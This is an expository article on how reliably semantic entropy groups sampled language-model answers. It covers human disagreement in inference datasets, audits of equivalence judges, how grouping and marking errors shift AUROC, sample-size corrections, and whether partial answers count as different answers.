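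If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the true answer, like repeated measurements of a table's length. Two camps of readers would produce two curves. The researchers fitted both models to some of each pair's ratings, then checked how well each model predicted ten ratings they had held back. A more flexible model nearly always fits the data used to fit it, but it predicts new people's ratings better only if the extra camp is real.

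For most pairs, one curve was enough to fit the ratings. For 20% of pairs, the fit included a second camp with more than a fifth of the weight, and these extra camps tended to reappear in the held-back ratings. Pairs rarely had more than two camps. In one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. In another, they disagreed about whether a person who "confesses that" something happened establishes that it did.

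Disagreement rose with added context, even though context leaves less to the imagination, in a smaller experiment that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call exploratory. People judged related words alone, then within sentences, then with a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For instance, people mostly agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking until they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, after which one group decided that it ruled picnicking out. Long passages are also more tiring to read, which would raise the variance by itself. But tiredness should not divide readers into separate camps, and the evidence for separate camps also grew between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

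### A hundred labels for each pair

The largest collection of repeated judgements is ChaosNLI, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). Its pairs come from existing datasets, including 1,514 from SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and 1,599 from MNLI, which covers fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other kinds of text. The researchers collected 100 new labels of entailment, neutral or contradiction for each pair. They rejected the roughly 40% of applicants who failed a test of five easy pairs, and blocked workers who passed but later did badly on easy pairs mixed in with the real ones.

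In one SNLI pair, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Of 100 new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. In another pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, so the dataset recorded that label, but 93 of 100 new annotators chose neutral. The new majority differed from the old one in 25% of the re-annotated SNLI pairs and 32% of the re-annotated MNLI pairs.

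Panels of five are too small for contested pairs. If 60% of all readers would choose entailment and the rest neutral, most members of a random panel of five would choose neutral about 32% of the time. Even with 100 votes, the majority label can differ between groups. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each set, and the two groups' majorities agreed on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MNLI pairs. The overall spread of opinion was very similar in both groups. There can therefore be a stable answer to what share of readers would accept an inference, even when there is no stable answer to whether it follows.

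These rates apply to unusually difficult pairs. The researchers chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, about 15% of the development sets. The pairs whose majority label changed make up only 4% to 5% of the full sets.

### Why readers disagree

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 60 others on which the original annotators had not reached a majority. They sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten kinds, grouped into three classes.

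| Class | Kind | What divides readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Lexical | How far a word reaches: do 40,000 people in a stadium count as "many"? |
| | Implicature | What the wording suggests but does not state: does "some" mean "not all"? |
| | Presupposition | What the wording takes for granted: does "What changed?" contradict "Nothing changed"? |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | Likely but uncertain conclusions: does a man who nods at a remark agree with it? |
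| | Imperfection | Typing errors and fragments |
| Underspecified guidelines | Coreference | Whether both sentences concern the same person, thing or event |
| | Temporal reference | Which moment the hypothesis is about |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | Whether a question can follow from anything |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimal additions | Whether to overlook a small detail that the premise lacks |
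| | High overlap | Whether shared wording makes a bad inference look good |

Likely but uncertain conclusions were the most common cause of disagreement, followed by the meanings of particular words. Sorting the pairs by cause also required judgement. On the pairs that both researchers classified, their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

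Similar vote counts can have different causes. When Sir James nods at the remark "It's absurd", 63 of 100 people conclude that he thinks it absurd and 35 choose neutral. All of them may consider this conclusion probable and differ only in how probable it must be before they call it entailment. Other splits arise because readers understand a sentence differently, and each reader may be quite certain. Clearer instructions about how confident to be might reduce the Sir James split, but they would not reduce splits between readers who have different events in mind.

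People can also agree strongly on a loose inference. One premise states that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 people chose entailment. But only 7 accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment, and 32 accepted one that changed "current history" to "current American history". Jiang and de Marneffe warn that accepting loose inferences could cause problems for anyone who tests for paraphrase by checking entailment in both directions, which is how semantic entropy usually groups answers. A judge trained on such labels may miss additions that matter to the user.

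### Mistakes and ambiguous sentences

Some of the disagreement must be error. To separate error from genuine differences of opinion, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation.

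In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction and two chose neutral. On review, the first two rejected their own explanations, so only the neutral label remained. Two colleagues still accepted the argument for contradiction, even though the annotator who wrote it had abandoned it.

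Errors of this kind appeared in 37.6% of the pairs. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to a still modest 0.50, and the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Carelessness therefore explains much of the disagreement, but far from all of it. The study had only four annotators, and the true error rate could be lower because people who reread their work may drop a defensible label when they have forgotten why they chose it.

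Ambiguity explains much of the remaining disagreement. For *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous in a way that affects the label. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Nine crowdworkers judged how it relates to a denial that a car hit the cat, and seven chose neutral while two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral when the researchers reworded the premise to express only worry, and all nine chose contradiction when they reworded it as bad news.

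Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement was 0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentences with explicit versions. The workers also marked 97% of the genuine interpretations as possible, including readings they had not chosen. Most could see both readings but could give only one label, so their disagreement did not reflect different ideas of what follows. The improvement is probably larger than it would be for ordinary disagreements, because the researchers had selected sentences with alternative readings that could be spelled out.

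Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that NLI systems should look for ambiguity before attempting inference. In their example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if Mary is a celebrity he admires from a distance. They also point out that no existing NLI dataset labelled pairs by type of ambiguity, which makes it hard to tell how much disagreement each type causes.

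Annotators who choose the same label may also interpret the sentences differently. In one example from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), several annotators chose neutral for the same pair about a woman's behaviour. One thought the hypothesis was nonsensical, while another reasoned that looking wholesome does not make a person discreet. Researchers increasingly collect such reasons along with the labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of entailment from both text and images, instructed annotators to give a label, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

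### The trouble with "neutral"

The boundary between entailment and neutral matters most for grouping compatible answers. "Paris" and "Rome" conflict, so almost any judge will separate them. When two answers could both be true, the judge has to decide whether either says something that doesn't follow from the other, and labels are less reliable here. When four of the AmbiEnt researchers labelled the same 50 pairs, their agreement was 0.65 for entailment and 0.62 for contradiction but only 0.44 for neutral. In the VariErr data, annotators were reluctant to give up neutral labels. Of the 153 neutral labels with explanations that failed review, 92 were rejected only by colleagues, while the annotators who had written them stood by them.

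Part of the difficulty is that "neutral" covers several situations. A hypothesis can be unrelated to the premise or likely but unproven, or readers may be unable to tell whether the two sentences concern the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reserves "neutral" for pairs that are clearly irrelevant to each other and adds a fourth label, "ambiguous", for those whose relation depends on an assumption about what the sentences refer to. Using these four labels, three of the paper's authors reached a kappa of 0.83 on a sample of 102 claims. That is high, but they had devised the scheme, and untrained readers might apply it less consistently.

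A dataset of sentence pairs from scientific papers shows a similar weakness. In *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025), labels that a program assigned from linking phrases matched the human labels more than 93% of the time for the other classes, but only 68.3% of the time for neutral. These figures compare people with a program, so they don't measure disagreement among people. The explanation is that sentences from the same abstract are usually related even when they aren't adjacent. Sampled answers to one question are also related, so few pairs of them will be neutral in the easy sense of having no connection.

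### How language models compare

An NLI model gives each label a probability. Nie and colleagues found in 2020 that these probabilities did not match the proportions of people who chose each label. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1. Two groups of 100 people differed by about 0.06 on SNLI pairs and 0.07 on MNLI pairs. The best model differed from people by 0.22 on SNLI, and on MNLI no model did better than giving every label a probability of one third.

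General-purpose language models have since come closer to matching the human spread of labels. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that larger models match it better than smaller ones, whereas the 2020 study had found no consistent benefit from size. Even the largest models differed from people much more than groups of people differed from one another. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that, on mathematical sentences, models spread their labels over the options less than people do.

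Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning brought nearly all of them closer to the spread of people's labels in ChaosNLI. They then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On MNLI pairs, this reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in how often the models chose the majority label, but only 9% of the variation in how closely their probabilities matched people's. The match in probabilities depended mainly on which model was answering. Reasoning therefore seems to determine which label a model ranks first, but to have little effect on how the model spreads probability across the labels.

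After reasoning, the seven models chose the majority label for 61% to 69% of the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained specifically on NLI data, had scored about 64% in 2020. So accuracy on contested pairs has improved little in several years, which is unsurprising given that a second group of 100 people matches the first group's majority on only 86% of them. The distances in the 2020 and 2026 studies may not be directly comparable, because the later study may omit a square root that the earlier one applies. Stronger models than these seven are now available and may do better.

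Training for reasoning can also make a model less sensitive to disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how people would divide over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check did worse than ordinary chat models on items that strongly divided people. Prompting an ordinary chat model to reason step by step improved its predictions. These findings are compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because they compared each model only with itself, before and after reasoning.

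Someone who groups answers can ignore much of this, because the standard procedure uses only the judge's top label. But that label still depends partly on the labels the judge was trained on. SICK, an older NLI dataset, has a revised edition with corrections to labels that did not follow logically. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) reports that a BERT model trained on the original labels gave the revised label for 20% of the changed pairs and 89% of the unchanged ones. Training on the revised labels raised the 20% to only 29%, so the changed pairs are probably hard as well as differently labelled.

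### A match needs two judgements

Suppose 80% of readers accept that answer A entails answer B, and 80% accept that B entails A. If each reader's two judgements were independent, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% would accept both and so treat the answers as equivalent. Without independence, the figure could range from 60%, if no reader rejects both entailments, to 80%, if the same readers reject both.

Independence is unlikely, partly because some people are stricter than others, and someone who is strict about A entailing B will probably be strict about the reverse. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the reviews in VariErr and found large, stable differences in how readily the annotators approved a label. Their estimates imply that, for a typical pair, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would approve about 97% of labels, and a judge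 one standard deviation stricter than average would approve about 76%. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimates come from only four people.

Both directions also contain the same words. A reader who takes "John and Anna are married" to mean that they are married to each other will probably do so whichever sentence comes first. Suppose 60% of readers always accept both directions, and the other 40% accept each direction half the time, independently. Then 80% of readers still accept each direction, but 70% now accept both. If one answer contains a detail that the other lacks, the two judgments can be negatively correlated instead, because readers who object to the detail reject only the direction that adds it.

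A model trained on majority labels can match the majority judgement in each direction and still merge answers that most people would not call equivalent. If 60% of readers accept the entailment in each direction, a model that predicted the majority perfectly would return "entailment" both times and merge the answers. Yet the share of readers who accept both directions could be as low as 20%, and would be 36% if the judgements were independent. Even with 80% support in each direction, 20% to 40% of readers would keep the answers apart.

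Asking people or models directly whether two answers mean the same thing would remove this discrepancy between the parts and the whole, but not the underlying disagreement.

### Why sampled answers may be easier

All these figures come from sentences written or selected for inference datasets, and some researchers deliberately looked for hard cases. People agree much more on ordinary pairs. In a pilot study for ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested SNLI pairs. An entropy of 0.31 corresponds to 5% to 10% of people dissenting, depending on the base of the logarithm.

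Sampled answers to a factual question should be even easier to judge. They are often short, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found the least disagreement over single words. The question usually settles which person, thing and time the answers concern, which removes much of the disagreement over reference. None of the ten causes in the taxonomy gives anyone a reason to judge that "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in meaning.

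Even so, people do not agree perfectly on plain paraphrases. Jiang and de Marneffe could find no source of disagreement in 11 of their pairs, and on average 84 of 100 people chose the majority label for these. For example, 86 people labelled a paraphrase about having your children do the yard work when they grow up as entailment. Some of the other 14 were probably inattentive, since the screened workers got about 8% of the easy test pairs wrong. A crowd like this will therefore rarely be unanimous, even about sentences that nobody would dispute on reflection.

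The advantage shrinks as answers get longer. Sentence-length answers can add small details, imply something without stating it, or use words like "many", and readers in the inference datasets disagree about each of these. *Math Natural Language Inference* notes that experts can differ even over mathematical texts.

None of these datasets contains judgements about whether two sampled answers to the same question are equivalent. The closest evidence comes from people reviewing a judge's decisions on model answers, as in the comparison with human raters that led Farquhar and colleagues to choose GPT-3.5. These checks use far fewer raters per pair than ChaosNLI, so they can catch a judge's obvious mistakes but cannot show how often a hundred readers would disagree about the same two answers.

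## How often are answers grouped wrongly, and how much does it change the score?

Researchers who use semantic entropy usually check their equivalence judge by hand on a small sample of answers, and four of these checks give a rough idea of how often judges make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked the NLI model in their original 2023 method. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares several kinds of judge with one person's groupings. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) checks a larger NLI model on short factual answers. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks general language models as judges of answers to questions about images.

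| Audit | Judge tested | Who set the standard | What they scored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn and colleagues | DeBERTa-large | The researchers | 300 samples from each of two datasets, as same or different in meaning | 92.7% right on TriviaQA, about 95% on CoQA |
| *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* | NLI model, GPT-4o-mini, embedding distances | One annotator | Whole groupings of 100 answers to each of 131 questions | 80% to 89% of pairs treated alike by the first two judges |
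| Lamb and colleagues | DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge | Claude 4.5, reviewed by people | Groupings of ten answers to each of 100 questions | 94% right |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters | Two annotators, after discussion | One agreement count for each of 100 lists of five answers | 66% exactly right, 91% within one |

The percentages are not comparable, because a judge can be right about most pairs of answers and still get most whole groupings wrong.

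### What each audit found

The 2023 figures come from ordinary sampling settings. Kuhn and colleagues also checked 100 of the judge's decisions on CoQA answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable words much more likely. Only 61% of those decisions were right. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and it is hard to say how nonsense should be grouped. The team got its best results at a temperature of 0.5.

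The audit with the most answers used POTATO, a set of questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers compared each judge's groups with the annotator's in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the annotator both put together or both kept apart. Normalised mutual information measures how well an answer's group in one sorting predicts its group in the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

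| Judge | Pairwise agreement, several meanings | Normalised mutual information, several meanings | Pairwise agreement, one meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| NLI model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embedding distance, strict threshold | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embedding distance, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

On the questions where the annotator found several meanings, mutual information is lower than pairwise agreement for every judge. Pairwise agreement counts every easy pair, such as "Africa" and "Asia", and a list of 100 answers contains 4,950 pairs. The last column covers questions where the annotator put all 100 answers in one group, so every disagreement is a false split. On average, GPT-4o-mini separated 20% of the pairs that belonged together and the NLI model separated 11%. These figures rest on one person's judgement,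 and another annotator might have grouped some answers differently.

Lamb and colleagues do not say whether their 94% counts questions, groups or pairs. If it counts questions, about six groupings in a hundred contained an error, which would be an excellent result. Most of the errors were false splits among "I don't know" answers. The human reviewers started from Claude's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with them. The team also converted numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping, because without this step NLI models often separated "20" from "twenty" and merged nearby dates such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988".

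The visual-reasoning audit has the lowest headline figure. For each list of five answers, the judge counts how many agree with one of them picked at random. The count was right for 66 lists and off by one for 25. The average error over all 100 lists was 0.49, so the other nine must have been off by about 2.7 on average, a serious mistake on a list of five. The annotators sometimes disagreed at first, so some of the 34 wrong counts may be on lists that people also find hard. The grouping can be wrong even when the count is right, because the judge may have counted the wrong answers or grouped the rest incorrectly.

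### From single tests to whole groupings

Sorting ten answers with one meaning takes nine comparisons, and all nine must be correct for the score to be exactly right. If each comparison is correct 92.7% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.927 to the ninth power, or 51%, so about half of such groupings would contain at least one mistake. At 61% accuracy, the chance would be about 1%. Ten answers that all differ need 45 comparisons, which gives a 3% chance of a perfect grouping at 92.7% accuracy.

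This is a rough estimate. With 300 labelled samples, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 90% to 96%, so the 51% could be anywhere from 39% to 69%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A judge that fails to match "20" with "twenty" will fail every time it compares them, so its errors will be concentrated in a few questions. More groupings would then be perfect than estimated, and the flawed ones would contain more mistakes.

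The 92.7% also combines accuracy on matching answers with accuracy on differing ones. The judge may be better or worse at matching pairs, which make up all nine comparisons in the example. Suppose two-thirds of the labelled samples really matched. The chance of getting all nine right would be 35% if every error were a false split, because the judge would recognise only 89% of matching pairs, and 100% if every error were a false merge. An audit has to report false splits and false merges separately to narrow that range. The 45 comparisons between differing answers are probably easier than average, since almost any judge can separate "Paris" from "Rome", so the 3% figure is probably too low.

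### How far a mistake moves the score

The effect of a single false split on the score depends on the number of samples. If all the answers mean the same thing, one false split adds 0.06 with 100 answers, 0.33 with ten, and 0.50 with five, the number used in the visual-reasoning benchmark. Using fewer samples saves money but makes the score more sensitive to each of the judge's mistakes.

If the answers divide evenly between two meanings, wrongly merging the two groups lowers the score by 0.69 whatever the sample size, but this takes more than one mistake. With ten answers, the sorting procedure compares each of the five answers in the second group with the first member of the first group, and the judge would have to accept all five as matches. A single wrong acceptance changes the split to six and four, which lowers the score only from 0.69 to 0.67. Complete mergers are therefore most likely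 when the judge consistently makes the same kind of error, such as treating nearby dates as equivalent. A single wrong acceptance matters more when one answer disagrees with the other nine, because it lowers the score from 0.33 to 0 and removes the only sign of uncertainty.

Pairwise agreement is a poor guide to how much grouping errors change the entropy. If a judge wrongly joins ten answers with ten different meanings into five groups of two, only five of the 45 pairs are wrong, so pairwise agreement is 0.89, but the entropy falls from 2.30 to 1.61. If the judge instead splits one answer from a group of ten that all mean the same thing, nine pairs are wrong and agreement drops to 0.80, but the entropy rises by only 0.33, about half the error in the first case.

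### Why AUROC can stay high

Since AUROC depends only on ranking, a grouping mistake matters only if it changes how a right answer ranks against a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and its uncertainty score is either low or high. With perfect grouping, 80 of the right answers have low scores and 80 of the wrong answers have high ones, so the AUROC is 0.80, counting ties as half. Now suppose the judge's random mistakes flip one score in ten. Only 74 right answers now have low scores and only 74 wrong answers have high ones, so the AUROC falls to 0.74, though the score still detects errors. Real scores take many values and most mistakes shift them only slightly, so the loss would usually be smaller.

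Grouping mistakes affect the score differently when they depend on the kind of answer. Suppose the judge wrongly splits only long answers, and long answers are mostly right. If a tenth of the right answers with low scores move to high, the AUROC falls to 0.76, and the model looks unsure whenever it gives a long answer. If long answers are mostly wrong, and a tenth of the wrong answers with low scores move to high instead, the AUROC rises to 0.81, which is better than with perfect grouping. That gain would disappear on a dataset where length and error are unrelated. Topic could have the same effect, for instance if the judge groups names well and dates badly, and the model is weak on dates.

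The margin for grouping errors depends on the task. In the 2023 experiments, wrong answers had on average about two more groups than right ones on TriviaQA, but only half a group more on CoQA (1.77 against 1.27). One false split adds a whole group, so on CoQA it can easily make a right answer look like a typical wrong one. Simply counting groups also worked much less well on CoQA than on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.66 against 0.79), even though the judge was slightly more accurate on CoQA, so the judge's accuracy alone does not predict how well the score will work.

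### Changing the judge

A more direct test is to change only the judge. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, report that their results remained stable when they used different language models for the grouping. However, they grouped clarifications of a question rather than answers to it. For example, "When did the series *The Office* end?" might refer to the American or the British version. Their method asks a model to list the possible readings, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. The AUROC in this study measures how well that score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. The stability is encouraging, but clarifications listed together may be easier to group than answers sampled separately.

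Their results also allow a comparison with a judge that never merges anything. Such a judge would put each of N clarifications in its own group, giving an entropy of ln N, which ranks questions exactly as one of their simpler scores does by just counting the clarifications. On AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous requests for database queries, the full method's grouping raised the AUROC by 7 to 15 points over the count, depending on the model. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the change ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 8. Using a reasonable judge thus matters a good deal on some tasks, even if the choice among reasonable judges matters much less.

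The POTATO audit also compares judges, but by how they group answers rather than by how well the resulting scores detect errors. The NLI model and GPT-4o-mini performed about equally, and the researchers used the NLI model for the rest of their work because it was cheaper. The choice of threshold mattered more than the type of judge. The embedding method represents each answer as a list of numbers and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Relaxing its threshold reduced mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27, though the looser setting still judged two-thirds of the pairs correctly.

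Other parts of the method can affect AUROC as much as the grouping does. When Lamb and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers had an AUROC of 0.755 with answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.833 at 0.5. Temperature changes the answers as well as the difficulty of sorting them, so this gap does not show how much the judge's mistakes lower AUROC. An older result from Kuhn and colleagues is similar and has the same limitation. On CoQA at high temperatures, where they measured the judge's accuracy at 61%, semantic entropy did worse than a length-adjusted entropy over wordings, which needs no judge.

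### When grouping and marking share mistakes

Marking an answer right or wrong against a reference also involves judging whether the two say the same thing. If the marking method makes the same mistakes as the judge that groups the answers, the evaluation can hide those mistakes.

Suppose that ten of the 100 right answers in the imaginary set of 200 questions are unusually long, and that the judge splits the samples for all ten questions, giving them high scores. Eight of the ten would otherwise have had low scores, so the true AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Now suppose the marking method also mistakes those ten long answers for wrong ones. Then 90 answers are marked right, of which 72 have low scores, and 110 are marked wrong, of which 90 have high scores. The measured AUROC is 0.81, so the researchers would conclude that the detector is slightly better than one with a perfect judge, even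 though its true AUROC is lower.

Marking by word overlap can produce this kind of error. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer right if its Rouge-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the whole reference matches, but only one of the answer's six words does. The usual version of Rouge-L, which balances these two proportions, gives 0.29, so the method would mark this correct answer wrong because it is a full sentence. The researchers checked 200 marks by hand on each dataset and found that 96% were right on TriviaQA, where reference answers are very short, and 89% on CoQA, where some are longer.

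On TriviaQA, the choice of marking method had little effect on the AUROC of semantic entropy, which stayed between 0.828 and 0.835 even though different overlap rules put the model's accuracy anywhere from 39% to 51%. On CoQA, requiring an exact match with the reference reduced the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675. This nine-point drop is bigger than the gap between competing uncertainty scores in many papers.

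Using different methods for grouping and marking reduces the risk of shared errors. Lamb and colleagues grouped answers with an NLI model but marked them mainly by word overlap and text matching. When they also marked TriviaQA answers with the NLI model, the two methods agreed on 91%. This is reassuring about the marks in general, but the marks on the other 9% depend on the method, and the comparison does not show whether the NLI model also tends to group those answers wrongly.

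One of their marking rules links the two steps in another way. It draws up to four answers at random from the group with the highest confidence and marks the model right if any of them matches the reference. Suppose five samples are right, five share the same wrong answer, and the judge merges all ten. The entropy is 0, so the model looks certain, and a random draw of four will include at least one right answer 98% of the time, so the model will almost always be marked right. The false merge then makes the uncertainty score look better when it should make it look worse. For Qwen with a tuned temperature, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.780 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, compared with 0.707 when the team marked a separately generated answer. Lamb and colleagues attribute the improvement to choosing the answer in a more principled way. That may be right, but lenient marking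 of mixed groups could explain some of it.

The overlap between steps is greatest when a single model does everything. In the main experiments of *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), one Qwen model both generates and evaluates the answers. The method samples 16 answers to each question, a language-model judge groups them, and an answer's confidence is the share of samples in its group. This gave an AUROC of 0.825 on 1,500 factual questions. A model that confuses two similar names could give both as answers, treat them as equivalent and accept either as correct, though nothing in the paper indicates that shared mistakes inflated the AUROC. To rule out judge bias, Matta and colleagues also tested nine other models with the same judge. This separates the model that answers from the model that evaluates, but only a different judge could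 show whether the results depend on this one.

### Too few samples

Even with a perfect judge, a score based on ten answers tends to be too low, because they miss some of the model's possible meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* uses a simple distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five possible meanings, the rarest would appear less than once, on average, in ten answers.

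The paper adapts a correction that ecologists use to estimate the diversity of a habitat from a limited number of sightings. Species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen, and groups with only one answer suggest the same about meanings. If n is the number of answers and f the number of groups with a single answer, the estimated coverage of the sample is

C = 1 − f/n.

Writing p for the share of answers in a group, the corrected entropy is

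H = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ), summed over the groups.

Multiplying each share by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in n answers. Dividing by it gives rare groups extra weight to account for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. If ten answers form groups of six, three and one, then C is 0.9, and the score rises from 0.90 to 1.06. The paper's own version also uses the NLI model's entailment probabilities to estimate how many meanings there are, so its coverage estimate is slightly different.

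To test the correction, the researchers treated semantic entropy from 100 answers as the true value and measured the error in estimates from ten answers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.3 to 1.4 nats before correction, depending on the model, and 0.8 to 0.9 after. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text, it was 0.3 to 0.8 before and 0.2 to 0.7 after. Wrongly merging two groups changes the score by at most 0.69 nats, so on questions with many possible answers, sampling too few answers can distort the score more than an occasional grouping mistake does.

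The effect on error detection is smaller, because underestimating the entropy of every uncertain question does not necessarily change how the questions rank. Lamb and colleagues found that AUROC hardly changed between 5 and 25 samples. The other study ranked eleven uncertainty scores by AUROC across five models. Corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, and uncorrected entropy came between seventh and eleventh.

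Having few samples lowers the score and false splits raise it, so the two errors can cancel out, and correcting only one of them can make the score less accurate. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing and the judge wrongly separates one. The uncorrected score is 0.33. In the correction for few samples, the lone answer counts as evidence of further unseen meanings, which raises the score to 0.53, although the true value is 0. Something similar happened on three POTATO questions, where a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten answers and the corrected score was at least ten times too high.

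False splits may also affect the reference value. If a judge wrongly puts one answer in ten in a group of its own, on a question where every answer means the same, ten answers will typically form groups of nine and one, with a score of 0.33. With 100 answers, there will typically be one group of 90 and ten groups of one, with a score of 0.56. The score rises with the sample size even though all the answers mean the same, so comparing the two scores would make ten answers look like too few. The study held its groupings fixed and did not test for this, though it does note that false splits can push the final estimate up. POTATO could help separate the error due to sample size from the error due to the judge, because a person has already grouped 100 answers to every question. Comparing the entropy of the human groups at ten and at 100 answers would show the effect of sample size alone, and comparing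 the entropy of the human and automatic groups at either size would show the effect of the judge.

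## Is a partial or more detailed answer a different answer?

A careful person would correct most of the mistakes in those audits. Some pairs are harder to judge because one answer contains everything in the other and adds more detail. For example, "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse. Strict mutual entailment always puts such answers in different groups, which users will not always want.

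Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a difference in detail made their method fail. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives only 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. Under strict mutual entailment, these three answers form two groups with probabilities of one third and two thirds, so the entropy is 0.64. Merging the groups reduces it to 0. The study's own score used ten answers. Semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation, while entropy over wordings, usually the weaker measure, did not. The researchers say that the difference between giving the full date and giving only the year would matter in some contexts but probably does not in this one.

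Attaching the question to the answers does not solve this problem, because a year still does not entail a day.

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of what encephalitis is an inflammation of. The central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, so the difference matters here. They advise anyone using the method in earnest to check examples from their own application.

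The two pairs have much the same logical structure, since one answer in each is a narrower version of the other. Yet the researchers would count the dates as the same answer and the body parts as different answers. No rule based only on entailment between the answers can do both.

Such pairs seem to be common. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, sampled answers from eight open models and used an NLI model to look for one-way entailment between groups of answers. On average across the eight models, they found at least one case in 64% of TriviaQA questions, 81% of BioASQ questions, 88% of questions from Google searches and 93% of SQuAD questions. Some of these cases are probably errors, because an NLI model that misses one direction of a true paraphrase will report one-way entailment.

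### Training a judge to compare only the fact in question

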